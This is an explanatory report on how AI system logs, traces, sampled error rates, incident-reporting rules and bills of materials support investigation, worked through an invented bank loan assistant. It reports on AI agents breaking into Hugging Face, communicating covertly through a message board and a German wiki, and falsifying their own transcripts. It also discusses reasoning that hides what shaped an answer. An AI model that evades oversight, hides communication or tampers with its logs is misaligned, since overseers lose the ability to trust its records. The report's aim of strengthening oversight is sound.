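  "errors": [{"component": "payslip_reader",
              "message": "page 4 unreadable",
              "handling": "continued without page 4"}],
  "output": {"recommendation": "refuse",
             "reason": "monthly income below 1800 euros"},
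  "human_review": {"reviewer": "staff-112",
                   "opened": "2026-10-05T09:30:58+02:00",
                   "decided": "2026-10-05T09:31:40+02:00",
                   "documents_opened": false,
                   "action": "accepted recommendation"}
}
```

An investigator could find a likely mistake in this log entry within a minute. The payslip reader failed on page 4, the assistant calculated the applicant's income without that page, and an employee accepted the result after 42 seconds without opening the documents. If page 4 showed another 500 euros a month, the applicant was above the limit. The entry does not prove that the missing page caused the refusal, but the bank now knows to check that page.

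Suppose the entry lacked the version numbers, and the bank was moving from version 2.2 to 2.3 that week, one branch at a time. The date alone would not show which version assessed this applicant, so nobody could tell whether the outside tester's report on version 2.3 was relevant, or which version to run again with the correct income. The entry needs a separate version number for the language model because the model's developer may update it while the assistant's name and number stay the same.

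If the entry left out the reviewer's action, it would look the same whether an employee had studied the file for twenty minutes or the software had sent the refusal automatically. The tester had found the assistant fit to help staff but unfit to refuse applicants by itself, and nobody could tell whether the bank had stayed within that limit. EU data protection law also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The bank would not know whether to fix the software or its own procedure.

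The full entry still has limits. Forty-two seconds suggests a careless check, but the employee may have read a paper copy first.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12, which applies to these systems from 2 December 2027, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring during operation.

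Articles 19 and 26 require both providers and deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for lending, so it does not expressly require the bank's log to include the version number or the reviewer's action.

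Each company also has to keep only the logs it controls. These duties do not cover the language model developer's log of the request, because the developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan assistant. The provider would have to arrange access to that log by contract.

Retention periods may differ too. A bank keeps its logs with the documents it must hold under financial services law, which can mean keeping them for years. Because the software company is not a bank, it could delete its logs after six months, including the steps that led to each recommendation.

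### Two unfinished standards

Two draft standards are meant to supply the technical detail. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers logging for any AI system. The European draft, CEN's prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, connects logging to the AI Act and refers to 24970 for much of the technical content. If the EU cites the finished European standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

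Neither standard seems to be finished. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, while prEN 18229-1 had only just gone out for comment. The project page of DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026), uses the name "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which could suggest that the standard is out, but the only text for sale there is the 2025 draft. No announcement of the final standard seems to have appeared by early December. The European editions of both standards are planned for mid-2027.

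The 2025 draft of 24970 describes three kinds of trigger for a log entry. Some come from ordinary operation, such as a user's request or a software error. Others come from automated monitoring, for example when a program detects possible bias or inputs unlike those the system was built for. The rest come from people who oversee the system. An entry typically includes a timestamp, the component it came from, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level.

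The provider also has to explain in the technical documentation how it chose which events to log, how precise the timestamps are, and what the system does if the log runs out of memory. Some logging software overwrites the oldest entries when full, and a reader who does not know this could mistake the gap for a period with no activity.

ISO/IEC concede in the introduction that developers cannot fully know what to log until a system is running. The European draft therefore includes a requirement to keep reassessing which events to log. Its definition of an event also covers an expected change that does not happen. At the bank, an employee's failure to check a refusal would count as an event. Without an entry for the missing check, a reader of the log can't tell whether the employee skipped it or the logging failed.

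CEN's draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The applicant needs more than this, because the assistant could pass both checks on the morning it missed page 4.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, shows a similar gap in 24970. As VDE describes it, the information to log is mostly about errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The payslip reader happened to report an error, but if it had misread 1,950 euros as 1,450, the software would have recorded a success, and only the logged input and result would have revealed the mistake.

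Neither draft requires a specific file layout. The information model in 24970 is an example that companies can adapt. Two companies could therefore follow the standard and still produce logs that software can't combine without extra work.

### Following an agent through its steps

A single entry is enough for a system that does one thing at a time. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, choose them as it goes, and hand some of the work to other agents. Its log is usually a trace, in which every step has its own identifier and a reference to the step that started it. Software can then arrange the steps as a tree. For the refusal, a simple trace might be:

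```
Step                                  Start      Who holds the details
Assess application A-20418            09:14:01   provider
  Read payslips                       09:14:01   provider
    Read page 4 (failed)              09:14:01   provider
  Fetch credit report                 09:14:02   credit agency
  Ask language model, version 7       09:14:02   developer
  Show recommendation to staff        09:14:07   bank
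```

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, defines common field names for such traces. Each step is a "span", and all spans in one task share a trace identifier. The project's conventions for generative AI include fields for the model provider, the model requested, the model that answered, the amount of text processed, and any tools or agents involved. Recording both models matters because companies often request a general name, such as "latest", and receive whichever version is current.

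By default, programs that follow these conventions leave out the text of the instructions, inputs and answers, because it can be long and private. A default trace of the refusal would show that a model answered within three seconds, but not what it recommended. The provider has to switch on text recording. The field names are still changing. In 2025, for example, the project replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name".

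Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, is designed for tests, so its logs normally keep the text. One file holds the test's settings and results and, for every test item, the messages, the model's answers, the tool calls and the scores. The outside tester could share this file with the provider fairly easily if the test applications contained no personal details. A bank could not share its live logs the same way, because they contain many payslips.

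Traces work best inside one company. To join logs from several companies, the provider has to send the trace identifier with each request, and the others have to store it. Many systems discard identifiers that arrive from outside. The credit agency's log might then show only that the provider's account requested 300 reports that morning, without linking any of them to application A-20418.

The investigator could try to match the entries by time, but clocks differ. If the developer's clock is four seconds slow, its log will show the answer at 09:14:01, before the provider sent the question. With hundreds of requests a minute, even a small difference can cause a wrong match. Companies may also use different names for the same version, or refuse access because their logs contain other customers' data. According to VDE's summary of 24970, a third party may see logs only if it has permission and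 can guarantee to store them securely and delete them afterwards.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

One investigation shows how much outsiders can learn from unusually rich records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

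Their two main sources were a copy of an unauthorised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. This showed that about 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators could also follow how the activity began, spread and died down. It seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing its answers.

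The investigators also checked how complete their records were. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity. The bank could run a similar check by picking 100 refusal letters and looking for the log entry behind each.

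Some of the uncertainty came from missing fields. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the missing times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions. A large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. A recorded reason for the end of each run might have explained this. The agents had also chosen their own names, and the investigators mistook one name for a phase of a project until their third visit.

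The investigators also found clear evidence that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they acknowledge that subtler changes would be harder to detect. They think it unlikely that agents had altered the copy of the message board, but could not rule it out, partly because OpenAI made the copy a week after the period under investigation. If a system can write to its own log, investigators need a copy that the system cannot access.

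Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents analyse most of the material. One agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

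OpenAI chose the period and supplied the data. It could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts and revised their account substantially as OpenAI gave them more. Anyone who receives only a selection of a company's logs is likely to form an account that needs similar revision, but they usually won't receive more logs to correct it.

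### Privacy, storage and retention

Logs detailed enough to reconstruct a decision contain sensitive information about applicants and staff. The bank can reduce the risk by using codes instead of names and storing the key separately. If it removed all identifying details, it could no longer find the applicant's entry when a complaint arrived. The reviewer's code also needs protection, because the bank could easily use a log meant for investigating refusals to time employees.

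Storing logs often costs less than people expect. If the bank receives 2,000 applications a day, each with 10 megabytes of scanned documents, copying them all into the log would take about 3.7 terabytes over six months. If the bank already stores the applications elsewhere, the log needs only a reference and a hash for each one. At 2 kilobytes per entry, six months of logs would take up less than 1 gigabyte. This works only if the bank keeps the documents as long as the log, because a reference to a deleted payslip is of little use.

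Analysing logs can be expensive. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free, to examine a few days of activity. Logging can also slow a system down, as ISO/IEC point out, so recording everything is not always sensible.

Keeping everything forever isn't sensible either, because EU data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it for its purpose. But six months is short for a refused loan, because the applicant may learn only later that others in the same position were accepted. CEN's draft has a better rule for irreversible harm, which is to keep the log until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. It is debatable whether a refused loan counts as irreversible, since some applicants will borrow elsewhere and others may lose a house.

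A reasonable compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The bank could keep the short entry for as long as an applicant can bring a claim, and delete the bulky intermediate text sooner unless someone complains or a court orders the bank to keep it. The contract between the bank, the provider and the developer should set matching periods, because otherwise the shortest one will limit what an investigator can reconstruct.

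### Written reasons may not be the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can give a wrong explanation of what the model did. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about a quarter of those cases. Newer models may do better, but someone reading a log usually can't tell whether a particular explanation is accurate.

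Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it suggests what to look for. Investigators can compare it with other evidence, as METR's team did by reading the agents' reasoning alongside their messages and actions.

The bank can also run an experiment to test whether the income figure changed the recommendation. In the log entry, the assistant's stated reason for recommending refusal was low income. Staff could run version 2.3 on the application 20 times with the income of 1,450 euros and 20 times with the corrected 1,950 euros, changing nothing else. If it recommended refusal 19 times with the first figure and once with the second, the missing page very probably made the difference. If it recommended refusal just as often with both, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The bank can run this experiment only if the log contains the exact versions and inputs and the provider and developer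 still have those versions available.

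## Reporting monitoring results and incidents

An experiment on a log entry can explain one refusal, but to find out how often the loan assistant makes the same mistake, the bank has to check many decisions and report the errors as a rate. If the errors have hurt people, someone may also have to write an incident report.

### Choosing what to watch

The bank could build a checklist by picking at least one measure for each of the six monitoring categories in the NIST publication by Rao and colleagues. Every measure needs a denominator, which is the number of cases in which the problem could have occurred.

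| Category | What the bank could count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Wrong recommendations | Recommendations that underwriters checked |
| Operational | Requests that failed or timed out | All requests |
| Human factors | Refusals that staff accepted without opening the documents | All refusals the assistant recommended |
| Security | Forged payslips that the assistant accepted | Forged payslips that the bank planted as a test |
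| Compliance | Refusals sent without a human check | All refusals |
| Large-scale impacts | Qualified applicants the bank refused, by group | Qualified applicants in each group |

The bank measures security with forgeries it plants itself because it can't count the real ones it missed. Failed requests are the easiest to count and wrong refusals are among the hardest, so it is tempting to report mostly on failed requests. Participants in NIST's workshops called this the streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys only where there is light.

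NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The result is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it can't show how common each difficulty is.

The participants often didn't know what to measure or what to do once they had found an anomaly, and they lacked correct answers to check a system's output against. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Participants also had trouble sharing information. A developer may not know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and passes on what it learns. Participants were unsure where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and saw few incentives to report incidents.

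### Checking a sample of decisions

Suppose the bank makes 20,000 decisions on personal loans in October 2026, all with version 2.3 of the assistant. Software picks 400 of them at random from the log. Underwriters review the complete files and find that 6 of the 400 decisions (1.5%) were wrong.

With so few errors, the bank should use the Wilson method for the confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

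Here p is 0.015, n is 400 and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 0.7% to 3.2%, or roughly 140 to 650 wrong decisions in the month. Reporting only "about 300" would make the bank's estimate look far more precise than it is.

The interval is valid only if the files were a random sample. If branch managers picked the files, or the underwriters looked only at cases that software had flagged as suspicious, the 1.5% would be a poor estimate for the other decisions. Flagging is still useful for finding errors, as long as people also check a random sample of the unflagged cases. The underwriters should not see the original decision until they have reached their own, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen.

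The bank's error rate of 1.5% is not directly comparable with the 12% from the outside test, because the tester counted errors in the assistant's recommendations, while the bank counted errors in final decisions, after staff had corrected some of the recommendations. For a fair comparison, the underwriters have to judge both the recommendations and the final decisions. Suppose 44 of the 400 recommendations were wrong (11%, with an interval of 8% to 14%) and staff corrected 38 of them. Then the assistant is performing about as it did in the test, and the 1.5% rate is low mostly because staff caught its errors. A manager who saw only the 1.5% might well decide that the staff checks were unnecessary.

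The 1.5% error rate also combines refusals with approvals. If the sample contained 100 refusals and 5 were wrong, the error rate for refusals was 5%, with an interval of 2% to 11%. This rate is more relevant to a refused applicant. The bank could narrow the interval next month by checking 200 refusals and 200 approvals.

It would then have to be careful with the total. Suppose it found 10 wrong refusals (5%) and 1 wrong approval (0.5%). Adding them up gives 11 errors in 400, or 2.75%, which is too high, because refusals make up half of this sample but only a quarter of the bank's decisions. Weighting each rate by its true share gives a better estimate:

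0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 0.5% ≈ 1.6%

### Deciding when to act

The bank should decide how many errors will make it act before it sees the results. Suppose the normal error rate is 1.5% and the bank wants to notice if it doubles. If it acts at 12 errors in 400, it will have a false alarm about one month in 50, but it will miss a real doubling nearly half the time in any given month. If it acts at 10 errors, it will catch about three-quarters of such months and have a false alarm about one month in 12. I would act at 10, since applicants losing their loans because of a missed doubling is worse than the bank paying some overtime for a false alarm.

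The bank should repeat the check after every update to the assistant, whatever the calendar says.

The finished record could be quite short:

> Underwriters reviewed a random sample of 400 of the 20,000 final decisions on personal loans made with assistant 2.3 from 1 to 31 October 2026. The review excluded 310 withdrawn applications. The underwriters, who had not seen the original decisions, found that 6 were wrong (1.5%, 95% interval 0.7% to 3.2%), including 5 refusals. Staff had corrected 38 of the assistant's 44 wrong recommendations. The number of wrong decisions did not reach 10, the trigger for action.

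The bank should send these results to the provider, because only the provider can combine results from all the banks that use the assistant. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, including data from deployers, but it doesn't specify a sample size or method.

### Complaints and clean records

Complaints are much easier to count than errors, but the count alone is misleading. Suppose the bank received 30 complaints in a month with 10,000 decisions and 45 in a month with 20,000. Complaints rose by half, but the rate fell from 0.30% to about 0.23% of decisions. Adding a complaints link to the refusal letter could also double the number of complaints without any change in the assistant.

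Even the rate of complaints is a poor guide to the rate of errors. People who get a loan by mistake rarely complain, and many people whom the bank wrongly refuses never find out. If 250 (5%) of October's 5,000 refusals were wrong and 15 of the 45 complaints were justified, complaints revealed only 6% of the wrong refusals.

A clean record can mislead too. Suppose the underwriters had found no errors in their 400 files. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives a good estimate of this rate. A clean sample of 400 is therefore still compatible with about 150 wrong decisions a month. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank would need to check about 30,000 decisions and find no errors. "No incidents reported" is even weaker evidence, because it leaves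 out how many cases were checked.

### One event under four sets of rules

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven choices in designing a reporting system, including its policy goal and whether an event must already have caused harm to be reportable. Existing rules differ so much on these choices that an event reportable under one can fall outside the scope of another.

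Suppose the bank discovers that the payslip reader usually fails on payslips in a foreign alphabet, and that the assistant continues without the missing page. As a result, the bank has refused 60 qualified applicants over three months, nearly all of the same ethnic origin.

| | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | The payslip event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Actual harm, including breaches of rights; possible harm counts as a "hazard" | Anyone, to whichever body adopts the framework | None | Counts |
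| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Probably counts |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Doesn't count |
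| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Doesn't count |

The OECD's framework is the broadest. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible fields from four existing sources and kept 29. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the companies involved and the version of the system are optional.

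Making fields such as the version number and date optional suits a refused applicant, who may not know these details. But nobody can match a report to a test of the same version if it omits the version number, or use it to calculate a monthly rate if it omits the date. Perset and colleagues allow others to make more fields compulsory. A sensible rule would make the version and date compulsory for companies and optional for everyone else.

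According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a breach of fundamental-rights law is reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. One of the draft's examples, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, closely resembles the payslip event. But the draft gives no number for "large scale", so the provider might argue that 60 people are too few. The case of the one applicant with the unreadable page 4 would almost certainly be too small, even though the draft also lists a mistaken loan refusal as an example of indirect harm.

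If the event does count, the bank has to tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the bank. The provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. It also has to inform the authority before it changes the system in a way that could obscure the cause, which might include repairing the payslip reader or editing its logs. If the same fault harmed applicants in three EU countries at once, it could be a widespread infringement, and the deadline would drop from 15 days to 2.

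No final guidance seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice that accompanied the draft, gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems such as this one to December 2027.

### Incidents with the most advanced models

The American laws cover much rarer events. Three of the four categories in SB 53 require actual harm. One of these, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), is a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. A report can be very brief. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must state the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

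Even the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify for mandatory reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it caused no known injuries, so it could qualify only under the fourth category. That category requires that a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They consider the last condition the hardest to meet.

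METR's investigation came out a month later. METR found that some agents had falsified their transcripts, which might help to establish deception but does not show how much the risk of catastrophe had risen. This supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection that a company may need a full investigation to know whether it must send the report meant to prompt that investigation. They would rather have companies report unexpected events and security failures before anyone is hurt, in exchange for less paperwork.

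In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. According to the Commission's reporting form, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a cybersecurity breach.

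Lawyers disagree about how far this duty reaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes one obstacle to applying the duty, which begins when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was never released, but the company told the AI Office about it anyway.

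### What incident collections leave out

Most public collections of AI incidents rely on news reports. The AI Incident Database's editors work largely from press reports, and the OECD's monitor automatically searches reputable media outlets. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists, and nobody can tell these apart without a denominator. Probably none of the invented bank's 250 wrong refusals in one month would make the news, although they outnumber the database's incidents for all of 2024.

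Some harms also cannot be seen in a single case. Each of the 60 applicants with foreign payslips sees only their own refusal, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the refusals. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that incident reports can capture harm spread across thousands of people in this way.

Medical incident records have large gaps even though reporting is compulsory. Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI, but another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. A required field for the AI's part in the event, like the one in the OECD framework, would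 address this problem if the person filing the report knew what part the AI had played.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found 943 incident reports for the 823 devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023, and nearly all the reports concerned fewer than five devices. The other 800 or so may be very safe, or their users may not recognise when the AI fails. Under-reporting is at least a plausible explanation, because it is normal for drugs. A 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

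Incomplete reports can still show what tends to go wrong. *More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 safety events and traced 82% to problems with the data that reached the device, such as poor images. The loan assistant's missing page is the same kind of failure. But the 82% is a share of reported events, and doctors may notice a bad image more easily than a bad calculation.

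The new state laws will not quickly add many incident reports to the public collections. Californians cannot obtain companies' incident reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and will have to rely on a summary that the state starts producing in 2027.

### What developers publish about use and misuse

Developers have far better data on how their models are used than any outside collection provides, and they have published more of it since 2025. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, used software to classify about a million conversations so that no person had to read them. They found that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, but that share depends on the sample, which left out business accounts. Anthropic uses a similar tool, Clio, to sort conversations by topic. Its creators acknowledge that it can't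 establish what a user intended and that its results may not hold for other companies' systems.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people a week. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the rate with its denominator, and for stating that the clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But outsiders have no access to the conversations or the classifier, so they cannot tell how many cases the classifier missed or wrongly included.

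Reports on misuse mostly give counts. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks, but nobody knows how many it failed to detect. The company also sent about 75,000 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. OpenAI attributed the rise to more users, new ways to upload images and more capacity for review. That explanation is plausible, so the figures can't show whether misuse per user increased.

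Reports of single incidents are also hard to check. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical traces they needed to confirm this or look for the attackers in their own networks. Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and marked the correction.

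In 2026, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. OpenAI had not yet disclosed the incident, which it confirmed on 5 September. The European Commission later said that it had received an incident report but did not say when. TNW points out that a system that relies on the provider to notice an event first does not work when the provider misses it.

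In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and which parts of the EU they had affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Several civil-society groups want the EU to build its own capacity to verify what companies declare, including their computing power use and test results.

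## Linking the records and showing they are unaltered

Accurate records can still mislead someone who reads them together. Suppose the refused applicant asks how the bank tested the loan assistant, and the bank sends the report on its own trial from June 2026. In that trial, the assistant stopped whenever it could not read a page and passed the application to an employee. But the log of the refusal shows that it could not read page 4 and continued anyway. Both records are correct, because the trial used version 2.2 and the refusal came from version 2.3, which has a new payslip reader. The assistant worked as the provider had designed it, but the bank had never tried that design. An applicant who missed the version numbers might think the log was wrong or that the assistant had a rare fault. The outside tester had examined version 2.3, but the bank sent the older report.

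### Identifiers and change histories

The applicant could easily spot the mismatch if both records had the same kind of identifier in the same place. Product names are not enough, since one model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in the results that Reuel and colleagues had to match. A good identifier always refers to the same thing, so once the provider has released version 2.3, even a one-line change needs a new version number.

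Models, systems, datasets and tests need identifiers. A test's identifier has to cover the questions, the answer key and the scoring software.

The provider should also keep a change history that lists what differs between versions, and should decide in advance which changes make an old test out of date. If it decides afterwards, it will be tempted to call every change minor. Rules for the loan assistant might look like this:

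| Change | Effect on earlier tests |
|---|---|
| New colours on the staff screen | None |
| The screen shows the recommendation before the documents | Accuracy results stand; repeat any test of how well staff catch errors |
| New payslip reader | Repeat the test on applications with payslips, including unreadable ones |
| New language model, or new instructions to it | Repeat the whole test |
| New income limit in the bank's lending rules | Correct the answer key, then repeat the whole test |

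Small changes can add up, so I would also repeat the whole test every six months, even if no single change required it.

### When the name stays the same

The provider reaches the language model through the developer's online service, so "Version 7" in the log is the developer's name for whichever model responded. The developer could change the model without changing the name.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for such changes. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some services report the highest ones. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 model services at 10 hosting companies every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the answer. These probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the average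 of 24 readings with the average of the next 24 and counted a change only if the difference was far outside that service's normal variation.

They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the services. All but three affected models with public weights, partly because most of the services offered such models. But the rates differed too, at about 0.3 changes per year of observation for services from OpenAI, xAI and Azure and about 1.1 for those from the other seven companies. OpenAI's 19 services had none.

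Nobody confirmed the changes. Two of the companies the researchers contacted would not share details, and two did not reply. Some of the changes may have been new hardware or software rather than a new model. The distinction is less important for the bank because either kind of change could alter a recommendation.

The method costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, reported probabilities. If the developer's service doesn't report them, the provider could run the same 50 invented applications every night and look for unusual differences. This would probably miss small changes to the model, but it would also cover the rest of the assistant, including its standing instructions, where changes can be serious. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with altered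 standing instructions on three occasions, which a check of the model's weights would not have detected. xAI blamed rogue employees and a bad update.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security group OWASP. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles, or sets of fields, for AI models and for datasets. CycloneDX has component types for both.

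A shortened CycloneDX record for the loan assistant could look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-09-01T08:00:00Z",
    "component": {"type": "application", "bom-ref": "assistant-2.3",
                  "name": "Loan assistant", "version": "2.3"}
  },
  "components": [
    {"type": "machine-learning-model", "bom-ref": "language-model-7",
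     "name": "Language model", "version": "7",
     "properties": [{"name": "hash", "value": "unknown"}]},
    {"type": "application", "bom-ref": "payslip-reader-5",
     "name": "Payslip reader", "version": "5",
     "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "41d0..."}]},
    {"type": "data", "bom-ref": "training-set-4",
     "name": "Training set", "version": "4",
     "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b7e2..."}]}
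  ],
  "dependencies": [
    {"ref": "assistant-2.3",
     "dependsOn": ["language-model-7", "payslip-reader-5",
                   "training-set-4"]}
  ]
}
```

Software can compare this list with the one for version 2.2 and report that the payslip reader went from version 4 to version 5. The bank would then know which part of its trial to repeat. If someone finds a fault in payslip reader 5, the provider can also search its lists for every product that contains that version.

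The language model's hash is unknown because the provider never receives the model file. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), voluntary guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of seven countries, recommends that authors state this openly. It also recommends identifiers and hashes for models and datasets, a version number and update time for the whole system, and the author's signature. Its performance section covers security and operations, such as uptime, but has no field for ordinary test results. The outside tester should therefore put the identifier and hash of the bill of materials in the test report, so that readers know exactly which combination of parts the tester examined.

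Most public models don't come with enough information for a useful bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. All of them had the required fields, but these cover only the file's basic structure and the model's identity, which the tool can fill in for almost any model. Fields about limitations, safety risks and environmental effects were often empty. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes the low use of bills of materials to limited awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping them up to date. Partly incompatible formats also hinder their use.

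### From a hash to a Merkle tree

Matching identifiers show which records belong together, but someone could still have edited a record after the dispute began. The usual protection combines several techniques, each preventing a different kind of tampering.

**Hash.** A file's hash changes if anyone edits the file. A SHA-256 hash, a common kind, is 32 bytes long however large the file is. There is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The hash covers the file's exact bytes, so saving a payslip again in another program can change the hash even if the page looks identical. A hash stored beside the file gives little protection, because whoever edits the file can replace the hash too.

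**Signature.** The provider signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. Readers also need to know whose key it is and whether a thief might have used it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) illustrates this with Sigstore, a software-signing service that combines signatures with identity checks and public records that others can monitor.

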